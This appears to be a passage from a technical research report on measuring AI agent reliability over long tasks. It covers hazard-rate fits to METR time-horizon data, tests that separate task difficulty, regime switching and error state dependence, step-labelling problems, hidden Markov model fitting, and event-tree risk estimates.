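Researchers met the same problem in a well-known set of AI results. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a person needs for each of its test tasks and then finds the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, its *50% time horizon*. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. The horizon would then work like a half-life:

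P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / horizon).

If the hazard were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the constant-hazard model's fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any of them can end the attempt. Ord also warned in a footnote that if some tasks were easier per minute than others, the combined hazard would fall over time even if the hazard within each task was constant.

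In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (not the economist behind the regime-switching regression) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if it is lower and rises if it is higher. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton's shapes were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time the length doubles, and with 0.37 it drops by 35%.

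This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. The change most affects estimates of very high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds with a constant hazard but only three seconds with a Weibull shape of 0.6. Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

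In November 2026 Zhao proved that neither curve can show a falling hazard within tasks. In Zhao's model, a task has an unknown difficulty Z, and the agent succeeds with probability

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where k is the shape within a task. METR's curve averages over tasks with different values of Z. This averaging makes success fall more slowly with length, so the shape of the average curve, κ, can't be higher than k, but it can be much lower. If Hamilton's fit gives 0.6, the shape within tasks could be 0.6, 1 or 2, with the hazard falling, constant or rising. Each is possible with a suitable spread of difficulty. In one of Zhao's simulations the hazard was constant within every task, and a Weibull fit still gave a shape of 0.53. The constant hazard that Ord gave up could therefore be right for individual tasks, as the footnote had allowed.

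### What repeated runs add

Two runs of the same task share its difficulty, so the chance that both succeed contains information that single runs lack. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, they both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). This is the chance that a single run would have if its hazard doubled. With a constant hazard, a single run on a task twice as long would have the same chance. If the hazard rises as the task goes on, a smaller increase in length is enough. In general,

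P(both runs succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t).

The differences are large enough to measure. For one of Zhao's example curves, two runs at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2, although all three values give the same curve for single runs.

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. There was some evidence of a rising hazard for leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, the intervals were entirely on the rising side for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five models with enough such runs in the newer one. However, when Zhao kept only the tasks that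 people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release had an interval entirely on the rising side. The evidence for a rise thus depends partly on how METR obtained the task lengths.

The start times matter because runs launched together might share a fault, such as a slow server. Their results would then agree more often, which looks the same as a rising hazard in this method.

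### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's method also compares tasks of different lengths, so interpreting k as the shape within a task requires assuming that the first half hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a half-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. If long tasks are harder from the start, the estimate of k tends to be too high.

Data on final outcomes can rarely test the assumption that tasks of all lengths share one survival curve. They contain only one success rate for each length, and a single curve can pass through any set of rates that falls as tasks get longer. A higher success rate on longer tasks would contradict the assumption, but the rates would usually still fall if longer tasks had harder early steps. To check for that, researchers have to record whether each run is still correct at some fixed step.

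Zhao did this with a simple arithmetic task. The language model gets a starting value and two lists of numbers, a and b, and has to work out

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for every k. The 24-step version is exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao gave 100 such problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, and ran each problem eight times at each length. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at length 24, but in only 573 of 800 at length 48. It did worse on the longer version of 65 problems and better on 17.

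Three more experiments on new problems gave the same result, including one with a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Zhao also split the effect into parts by giving the model long lists but asking only for the first half of the answers. The table gives each part in percentage points.

| Part of the drop in accuracy on the shared steps | Qwen3-8B, 24 or 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 or 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
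| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More answers requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence asking for only half the answers | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists account for essentially all of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. Part of gpt-oss-20b's drop comes from 69 long runs that gave no readable answer, but the drop would still be at least 22.8 points if all 69 had been correct. The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task, in the direction that would make the hazard in METR's data appear to rise. Nobody has yet tested the assumption on METR's own tasks, which differ greatly from arithmetic on lists.

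Zhao's data also allow a check that uses runs of only one length, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. If a model gets the first 24 steps of a problem right with probability p, and its average hazard doesn't rise in the second half, it should get all 48 right with probability at least p². In the pilot, the share of perfect 48-step runs was 49.5 percentage points lower than the average of p². So errors came faster in the second half on at least some problems.

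Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this, because p is specific to each problem. Earlier wrong answers can't explain it either, because the check counts only first errors. Either the model's condition changed during the run or the later steps were harder, perhaps because the model had to find numbers further down a list. When Zhao posed the second half as a new task, starting from the correct middle value, the failure rate returned to that of a short task. Both explanations fit this result, because the new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning.

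### Success rates on longer agent tasks

The causes are even harder to separate in real agent tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. With a standard agent design, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

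They argue that correlated errors make success fall faster than it would if errors were independent. But positive correlation normally raises the chance of a run without errors, as it did for the two-regime agent.

Most of the models Khanal and colleagues tested don't show the faster decline either. The researchers treat a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four times the length of a short one. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it should succeed on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones, but it succeeded on only 22%. But when we repeat this calculation for all ten models, eight did better on long tasks than independent errors would predict.

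The factor of four is also a guess about how many chances the agent has to go wrong. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit, scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while scores in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

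Khanal and colleagues also found that more runs ended before the first subtask was complete when tasks were longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They see this as a direct sign of correlated errors, but errors have little time to build up before the first subtask is over. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the beginning, as in Zhao's experiments.

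Their most direct attempt to detect a regime is a measure of "meltdown", but it is poor evidence of a degraded regime. It flags an agent when the variety of tools in its last five calls rises above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, a flag requires at least four different tools. The measure would therefore miss an agent stuck repeating one command, and it might flag one that listed files, read one, edited it and ran a test. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate, at 19%, although it was one of the best models on the longest tasks.

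### Do errors cause more errors?

The best evidence of state dependence comes from an experiment in which the researchers inserted the errors themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong.

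The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as more errors were inserted into its history. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Task difficulty and existing regimes can't explain the additional loss when errors were inserted, because the same model faced the same task with different histories.

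Larger models were just as susceptible to the effect of seeing their own errors, but models that reason before answering were not affected. Leading models now usually reason this way, so the effect may be small for them, at least on simple tasks. An error can still do lasting damage in other ways, such as by corrupting a file.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in recorded runs of 22 models, each of which attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee called a tool standard for a task if more than half of the successful runs by unrelated models had used it. A call to a non-standard tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-standard too. Lee studied only cases in which the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task, so overall task difficulty can't explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

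Lee's result shows that non-standard calls cluster, but it doesn't separate state dependence from regimes, because Lee did not insert any of the calls. An agent in a degraded regime might make several in a row even if none of them caused the next. An agent trying an unusual but reasonable approach might also call the same unusual tool several times.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another result that may look like state dependence but can be explained without any change in the agent. When GPT-4 edited code in SWE-agent, an older agent, an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability 0.778 and the agent immediately tries again after 63% of its failures. Its chance of eventual success is then about 90.5% before the first attempt and about 57% after one failure, because it has used up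 one attempt and may not make another.

However, the chance of recovery would then stay at 57.2% after a second or third failure. The original study, *SWE-agent* (2024), found that this chance kept falling as failed edits accumulated. State dependence could cause this, but so could difficulty, because edits that fail several times are mostly hard.

### A model of contamination and recovery

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also offers a simple model of state dependence. A run can be clean, contaminated by an earlier error, or failed beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r and fails with probability b. The matrix of moves is

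K = [1 − q, q, 0; r, 1 − r − b, b; 0, 0, 1].

With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and no recovery, a run that starts clean has a 0.11 chance of lasting 100 steps without failing. If r is 0.25, five in six contaminated runs recover before they fail, and the chance rises to 0.64. Halving the rate of new errors without adding recovery would raise the chance from 0.11 to only 0.31. These values are illustrative, but the comparison explains why the study emphasizes detecting and repairing errors.

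The study's records suggest that agents rarely recover in runs that end in failure. According to a language model's annotations of 95 failed runs, agents kept and reused an error in 74. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven, and no response completely removed the error. These figures can't be used to estimate r because the study left out runs that recovered and then succeeded.

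The model has the same form as the piping model, with contamination in place of a flaw. It is also a two-regime model in which only the degraded regime can produce a failure. An analyst who recorded only failures therefore could not tell whether an error or something else had put the agent in the degraded regime. To find out, the analyst would need a record of the errors themselves, and preferably some control over them.

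### Interventions that separate the explanations

An intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit the same records. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation alone were true.

| Intervention | Task difficulty | Switching regimes | State dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task from the start | The same tasks go badly each time | Bad spells come at different points in different runs | Runs go badly after an error |
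| Insert an error | No effect on later error rates | No effect | More errors afterwards |
| Correct an error and any damage | No effect | No effect | Fewer errors afterwards |
| Reset the context | No effect | Ends the spell, if its cause is in the context | Removes effects of the context, but not damaged files |

Repeating tasks is the easiest of these, and it already shows that difficulty matters a great deal. In Lee's data, 65% of model-task pairs failed all three times, 12.5% succeeded all three times, and 22.5% had mixed results. The mixed share would have been 54% if every pair had had the overall success rate of 24%. The differences between pairs reflect the model's ability as well as the task's difficulty.

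*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses repeated runs of the same tasks to re-examine monitors that try to predict failure. A monitor tested on many tasks can score well just by recognising the hard ones. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study found that almost all the comparisons behind the usual scores were between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, predictions of which attempts at the same task would fail were close to chance. A monitor like that would not detect a change of regime, though it might identify hard tasks.

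Inserting errors is more work, because they have to look like the agent's own. If the agent recognises an inserted error as foreign, it may not react as it would to its own mistake. If a researcher corrects an error by fixing a broken file but leaves the failed command in the agent's context, the command may still influence the agent. The researcher could measure each effect by changing the file and the context separately.

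A context reset can't distinguish regimes from state dependence by itself, since it might end a bad spell of either kind. Even if a reset helps, the researcher still has to insert errors to learn how such spells begin. There is little direct evidence so far on how well resets work for agents. Khanal and colleagues recommend one after a meltdown but did not test it. Lee estimates from the recorded runs that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the standard tools would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. In the annotated failures, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

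Researchers should also choose at random which runs to reset. Suppose someone resets the two-regime agent after every error, and the reset does nothing. The chance of an error still falls from 0.042 on the next step to 0.014 fifty steps later, because most degraded spells end by themselves. Comparing these two rates would make the reset appear to prevent two thirds of the errors. The researcher could instead flip a coin after each error, reset the agent only on heads, and compare the two groups.

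## How could a regime model be fitted to agent trajectories?

No published study appears to have fitted a regime model to labelled steps from many agent runs and compared it with simpler explanations. Researchers have tried many parts of the procedure below separately, some on AI agents and some in medicine or labour economics, but the full sequence of models and the sample sizes are proposals.

### Choosing the unit

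An error rate needs a unit of exposure, such as a step, a token or a minute of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so an agent that wastes many steps can have a low error rate per step. Human-equivalent minutes avoid this problem because they measure the length of the task, not the run. But each task usually has only one figure, so they can't show when a regime began.

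The step is probably the best default unit, because a labeller can judge each one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. But step size varies between agents. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) gave agents long tasks in test environments built from ordinary software. With a limit of 2,000 steps, GPT-5.4 averaged 242 steps and about $18 per run, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1,300 steps and about $16. Comparing their errors per step would tell us little about which was more reliable.

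An analyst should fit a separate model to each agent and record the number of tokens in each step. If errors occur at a constant rate r per token, the chance of at least one error in a step of x tokens is 1 − e^(−rx). The analyst can also fit this version and keep whichever model predicts new runs better.

### Labelling every step

Fitting the model requires a label for each step of both successful and failed runs, including the steps after the first error. Each step should be judged by the situation in which it began. If an agent opens the wrong file and then summarises it accurately, it has made one error, not two.

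Existing labels often follow a different rule. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. After an error, every step that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent corrected the error or moved to an unrelated subtask. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a stretch of work as an error if it relies on an earlier mistake. These rules help find harmful steps, but they turn one mistake into a burst of errors. A hidden Markov model could then find a degraded regime that exists only because of the labelling rule. Labellers can avoid this by recording where each error began separately from the steps it affected.

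People also disagree about what counts as an error. Fan and colleagues' experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three people to find every error in 50 failed runs, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study counted a step as an error only if all three had marked it, which gave 381 errors. This rule reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If each person independently caught 90% of the real errors, the rule would keep only 73% of them.

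Language models label steps more cheaply than experts, but less accurately. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the experts on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of runs. Long runs are probably harder to label. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, the best method that Qi and colleagues tested found the error responsible for the failure only 24% of the time. If a labeller becomes less accurate late in a run, the agent's error rate will appear to change even if it hasn't.

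### What mislabelled steps do to the estimates

Overall accuracy isn't a good measure of a labeller when errors are rare. Someone who called every step correct would be right about 98.8% of the two-regime agent's steps. The analyst needs two separate figures: the share of real errors that the labeller misses, m, and the share of correct steps that the labeller wrongly flags, f. If a regime's true error rate is r, its rate of flagged steps is

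r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose m is 20% and f is 1%. The normal regime's apparent error rate rises from 0.002 to 0.0116, while the degraded regime's barely changes, from 0.05 to 0.0495. The degraded regime then looks about four times as error-prone as the normal one, instead of 25 times. Just over half of all flagged steps are false alarms.

Mislabelling does more damage if the analyst labels the regimes directly and counts the switches. Suppose a labeller marks each step as normal or degraded and gets a random 5% wrong. One wrong label in the middle of a spell creates two false switches. The chance of moving from normal to degraded then appears to be 0.07 when it is really 0.01, and the average degraded spell appears to last about four steps when it really lasts 25.

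Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, found the same problem in a US employment survey. Mistakes in people's recorded status produced false moves between labour market states, so the usual measures might understate how long unemployment lasts. If mistakes persist, the bias can run in the opposite direction. Feng, Hu and Sun (2025), in *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics*, allowed for persistent mistakes and concluded that the data had understated mobility. A labeller who misunderstands a task and marks ten correct steps in a row as errors would similarly make bad spells look longer than they are.

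A hidden Markov model can include the labeller's mistakes. *Prognosis of high‐risk human papillomavirus‐related cervical lesions* describes a medical model with one part for changes in the true condition and another for the chance of each diagnosis given that condition. For an agent, the formula above would replace the error rate in each regime. If mislabelling is random from step to step, it doesn't bias the estimated switching probabilities, but it makes them less certain. The labels alone can't determine r, m and f separately, so the analyst has to measure m and f another way.

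One way is *double sampling*, in which a more accurate method checks part of the data. Tzavidis, in *Correcting for Misclassification Error in Gross Flows Using Double Sampling*, uses it to correct counts of moves between states. Suppose a language model labels 20,000 of the two-regime agent's steps, with the same m and f as before. It flags about 383 steps. Experts check all of these and find that about 186 are real errors. They also check 2,000 of the 19,617 unflagged steps and find about five more errors. This suggests that the labeller missed about 46 errors in total, with a standard error of about 21. The miss rate is therefore much harder to estimate precisely than the false alarm rate.

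The experts shouldn't know which steps the language model flagged. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers worked without seeing the language model's verdict and took 8 to 12 minutes per run. At that pace, reviewing 200 runs would take about 33 hours, and runs of 100 steps could easily take longer each to review.

### Runs that end early

A run that reaches its budget limit is *censored*, meaning the analyst doesn't know what would have happened next. The analyst should use every step the run completed but not count the cutoff as a failure. Aggarwal and colleagues show how much a budget limit can affect results. GPT-5.4 passed 3.0% of the long tasks when each run could cost at most $5, which it usually spent within 100 steps. It passed 27.5% after they removed the cost limit and raised the step limit from 500 to 2,000.

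Censoring can still cause bias if the cutoff depends on the regime. An agent that writes more when degraded would reach a cost limit sooner during bad spells, so the late steps in the data would come mostly from runs that were going well. A fixed step limit avoids this. If a cost limit is necessary, the analyst can include each step's token count in the model's observations.

Crashes need their own category. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 26 of 58 failed runs in one part of Who&When, a public dataset, ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or were incomplete. Excluding such runs is reasonable in a study of agent behaviour, but it could bias an error rate if crashes are more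 common on hard tasks.

An analyst should model an agent's own decision to stop as another outcome, not as censoring. The smallest model in *AgentProcessBench* had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks.

### A worked case of hazard regression

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used hazard regression to study how long language models keep to a plan. The study adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended the run. The study collected 84,540 runs from eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

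Each model faced 64 conditions. These varied the age of the persona in the prompt, how much it liked marshmallows, whether the model could see what others had done, and whether it had to question itself before answering. The regression is

log(h / (1 − h)) = a_t + b × conditions,

where h is the chance of claiming at step t, given that the model has waited so far. The baseline a_t is different for each step, and b contains the effects of the conditions and of the choice of language model. A run that claims at the third step contributes two zeros and a one. A run that never claims contributes 20 zeros and is censored.

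The models claimed early in about one run in six. The hazard was about 6% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% over the other 19. The odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.60 times as high for an older persona. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing what others did had no detectable effect.

The hazard had one of three shapes, depending on the model. It was nearly flat for some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and peaked early for others, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again near the end. The early peak shrank when Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, so part of it came from differences between prompts, which act like differences in task difficulty.

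Fixed differences between runs only make the hazard fall, so they can't explain the late rise by themselves. But the prompt included how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so the rise may be a response to that count. The regression also uses one baseline curve for all eight models, although their hazards had different shapes. It would be better to fit a separate curve for each model.

Since a claim ends the run, these data have the same limitation as first-error times and can't separate changing regimes from fixed differences.

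### A ladder of models

An analyst should start with the simplest explanation and add one feature at a time. Each model in the table gives the log-odds of an error at step t.

| Model | Log-odds of an error at step t | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | a | Independent errors |
| Hazard regression | a_t + b × covariates | Effects of step number, context length or type of action |
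| Task effects | The same + u_task | Some tasks are harder throughout |
| Last outcome | The same + d × (1 if the last step was an error) | An error makes the next one more likely |
| Hidden regimes | The same + g × (1 if degraded) | Bad spells that start and end |
| Drifting variable | The same as for last outcome + z_t | A condition that gradually gets better or worse |

All six models have to use the same steps, including those after the first error. Otherwise their likelihoods aren't comparable.

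The task effect u_task is a frailty, and estimating it well requires several runs of each task. The last-outcome term is the simplest form of state dependence. If errors do lasting damage, the analyst can add the number of uncorrected errors so far. In the regime model, covariates such as context length can also affect the switching probabilities.

In the last model, the hidden variable moves a little at each step:

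z_t = φ × z_(t−1) + noise.

When φ is near one, the agent's condition changes slowly. To fit the model, the analyst can divide the range of z into about 50 narrow intervals and treat them as the states of a hidden Markov model. Even with this many states, the switching probabilities depend only on φ and the size of the noise.

The drifting model is the hardest to distinguish from the regime model. With φ at 0.95, the correlation between errors would fade with the number of steps between them almost exactly as it does for the two-regime agent. The analyst would have to look at finer patterns, such as whether the error rate jumps between two levels or also spends time in between. If the data don't clearly favor one model, the analyst should report both.

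### Testing on new runs and new tasks

The comparison needs whole runs or whole tasks held out from fitting. Held-out runs test whether the same kinds of bad spell happen again on a task already in the fitting data, while held-out tasks test whether the model works for the new tasks that users will bring. Holding out only the later steps of each run isn't enough, because they share a task with the earlier steps, and a model that captures only how hard the task is can still predict them well.

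With 40 tasks and five runs of each, for example, an analyst could hold out eight whole tasks and one run of each of the other 32, leaving 128 of the 200 runs for fitting. Similar tasks should go on the same side of the split, because a held-out task isn't really new if the fitted data contain a near copy. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of tasks from 1 to 8, linked pairs that scored at least 4, and put each linked group entirely in either the training or the test set.

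The analyst should also simulate runs from the fitted model and compare their bursts of errors with those in the real runs. About 29% of the two-regime agent's errors are followed by another within ten steps, compared with 11% if errors occur independently at the same average rate. The share would also be 29% for the agent with fixed task difficulty, but the two agents differ in their error rate 50 steps after an error, so the simulations should match that rate too.

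### Recovering known regimes

Before trusting the estimates, an analyst should check that the method can recover known regimes. The analyst simulates data with chosen parameters, matching the real data in the number and length of runs and the rate of mislabelling, then fits the model and compares the estimates with the chosen values. *A Bayesian Approach to Multi-State Hidden Markov Models* (2018) includes a test of this kind on synthetic data that resemble records from a dementia study.

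The test can reveal serious errors in both the estimates and their stated uncertainty. In one scenario in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), the true rate of disease progression was 0.100, but the average estimate over 200 simulations was 0.650. In a simulation in *Modelling multi-scale state-switching functional data with hidden Markov models* (2021), estimates of one switching probability had a standard deviation of 0.257 across data sets, but the fitted model's standard error was typically about 0.052. A confidence interval based on that standard error would have been far too narrow.

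### How many runs are enough?

The two-regime example gives a rough idea of how much data is needed. The table assumes runs of 100 steps that start in the long-run mix of regimes. The standard errors are a best case because they assume the analyst can see the regime at every step.

| Quantity | 20 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the normal regime | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Steps in the degraded regime | 400 | 4,000 |
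| Moves from normal to degraded | 16 | 160 |
| Errors in the degraded regime | 20 | 200 |
| Errors in the normal regime | 3 | 32 |
| Pairs of errors on consecutive steps | 1 | 10 |
| Standard error of the degraded error rate | 22% of its value | 7% |
| Standard error of the normal error rate | 56% | 18% |
| Standard error of the chance of becoming degraded | 25% | 8% |

Twenty runs are clearly too few. Three errors give very little information about the normal regime, and a labeller who wrongly flagged 1% of correct steps would add 16 false errors. The true regime model would improve the log-likelihood by about 5 on average over a constant rate. BIC requires an improvement of more than 11 for the three extra parameters, so it would usually select the constant rate even though the agent has two regimes.

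With 200 runs, the average improvement is nearly 50 and BIC requires about 15, so the analyst would almost certainly reject a constant rate. However, a constant rate is the easiest alternative to reject. Ruling out task effects or a drifting variable would take more data, because either could explain many of the same bursts.

Estimating the effect of a covariate also requires many switches between regimes. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a long context makes the agent more likely to become degraded, and half of the normal steps have a long context. Even if the regimes were visible, the analyst could estimate the effect on the odds from 20 runs only to within a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. With 200 runs, the factor would be about 1.4.

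### What public data are available?

Several research groups have published agent runs with labels inside them, but none of these sets was designed for fitting regimes.

| Source | Data | What the labels mark | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 runs, 8,509 steps | Every step as correct, neutral or incorrect | Long runs, and labels that separate new errors from their consequences |
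| Zhao and colleagues | 1,794 runs, over 63,000 steps | In failed runs, the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign | A label for every step |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,790 runs, 1,000 of them in the final benchmark | Stretches of work that contain or rely on a harmful error | Labels for single steps and for errors that the agent corrected |
| Qi and colleagues | 486 failed runs | The one error responsible for the failure | Successful runs and all other errors |
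| Aggarwal and colleagues | 2,981 runs | 15 kinds of behaviour | Error labels |

The first set comes closest to what a regime model needs, but its runs average only 8.5 steps. A degraded spell of 25 steps would usually outlast the run, so it would look the same as a hard task.

Errors in successful runs matter because agents often recover. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In the 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues studied in detail, agents later repaired 62% of the errors that hadn't caused the failure. An analyst who used only the decisive errors in failed runs would therefore greatly underestimate the error rate. An analyst who used the thousand runs in Wang and colleagues' final benchmark would overestimate it, because the benchmark includes only runs with at least one error.

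*TrajAD* (2026) describes another dataset, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty run. But the faults are synthetic, so their timing can't show when agents go wrong on their own.

The *Gym-Anything* analysis covers 701 successful and 2,280 failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash. A language model summarised each run without being told the result, and the researchers used these summaries to identify 15 common behaviours. Retry loops made up 78% of the steps in failed runs and 39% in successful ones. Retries can be a sign of a degraded regime, but an agent in good condition might also keep retrying if it couldn't log in. Problems such as failed logins and unreachable services accounted for 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in successful ones.

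The three largest datasets with error labels also have only one run per agent-task pair, which is too few to separate regimes from task difficulty.

### When the agent changes

The fitted parameters describe a language model together with its tools and instructions. Changing any of these can change the error rates or the switching probabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, passed 19% of tasks with one agent design and 40% with another. A new model version or tool set therefore needs a new fit or evidence that the old parameters still hold.

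To test this, an analyst can fit the old and new runs twice, once with shared parameters and once with separate ones. The two-regime model has four parameters, so separate values add four more. If the old parameters still hold, twice the improvement in log-likelihood will exceed 9.5 only about 5% of the time. This threshold assumes plenty of data and two clearly different regimes, so finding it by simulation is safer with small samples.

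A small test can easily miss a real change. In 20 new runs, the two-regime agent would make 23 errors on average, but anything from about 10 to 36 would be consistent with the old parameters. A version that made half as many errors would usually fall within that range. With 200 runs, the range is about 190 to 275 errors, so a change of 20% or more would probably show up in the average. But a version with shorter, more frequent bad spells could have the same average, so the analyst should also compare the bursts of errors.

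## What would a regime model change in a risk estimate?

A risk estimate combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm often requires several things to go wrong, such as an agent making a mistake and a reviewer missing it. The average error rate is then not enough to estimate the probability of harm, which also depends on how often errors coincide.

### The regime as a branch of an event tree

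An *event tree* starts with one event and branches wherever something can go right or wrong. The probability of each path is the product of its branch probabilities, each conditional on the branches before it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the method was first used on a large scale in a 1975 US study of reactor accidents.

Suppose the two-regime agent edits a live database and a second copy of the agent reviews each edit. The database loses data only if both copies make an error at the same step. If the copies share a regime, the regime has to be the first branch, because it affects the branches for both copies' errors.

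| Regime | Probability of the regime | Agent errs | Reviewer errs | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000003 |
| Degraded | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000500 |

The two paths add up to 0.00050. An analyst who multiplied the average error rates would get 0.0116² = 0.00013, which is too low by a factor of 3.7.

The higher figure is right if something outside both copies, such as an overloaded server or a confusing instruction, puts them in the same regime. The lower figure, 0.00013, is right if each copy's regime depends only on its own context. If the copies shared a regime half the time and were independent otherwise, the figure would be 0.00032.

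A single regime branch also assumes that the regime lasts from one event to the next. Suppose one agent makes a backup and, k steps later, deletes the original, so that data disappear only if it errs both times. The probability is

0.0116² + 0.000369 × 0.95^k.

This is 0.00048 if the two steps are consecutive, 0.00024 if they are 25 steps apart, and 0.00014 if they are 100 apart. A dynamic model computes these figures by carrying the regime probabilities forward from one event to the next.

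Engineers already use trees of this kind for power cuts that spread through a grid. In *Management of Cascading Outage Risk* (2017), each level of the tree is an interval of time, and the probability of the next outage depends on the whole sequence so far. A regime model doesn't need to keep the whole sequence, because the current regime probabilities summarise everything in the record that matters for the next step. According to *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), dynamic event trees are the most commonly used dynamic approach because they fit directly into conventional assessments.

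### Dependence in published AI risk models

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) breaks a scenario into conditional steps. In a simple case, it multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. It tells assessors to consider how one step affects the next, but the framework has no state that passes between steps. It also places each likelihood in a broad band bounded by powers of ten, so the two answers for the database, 0.00013 and 0.00050, would probably fall in the same band.

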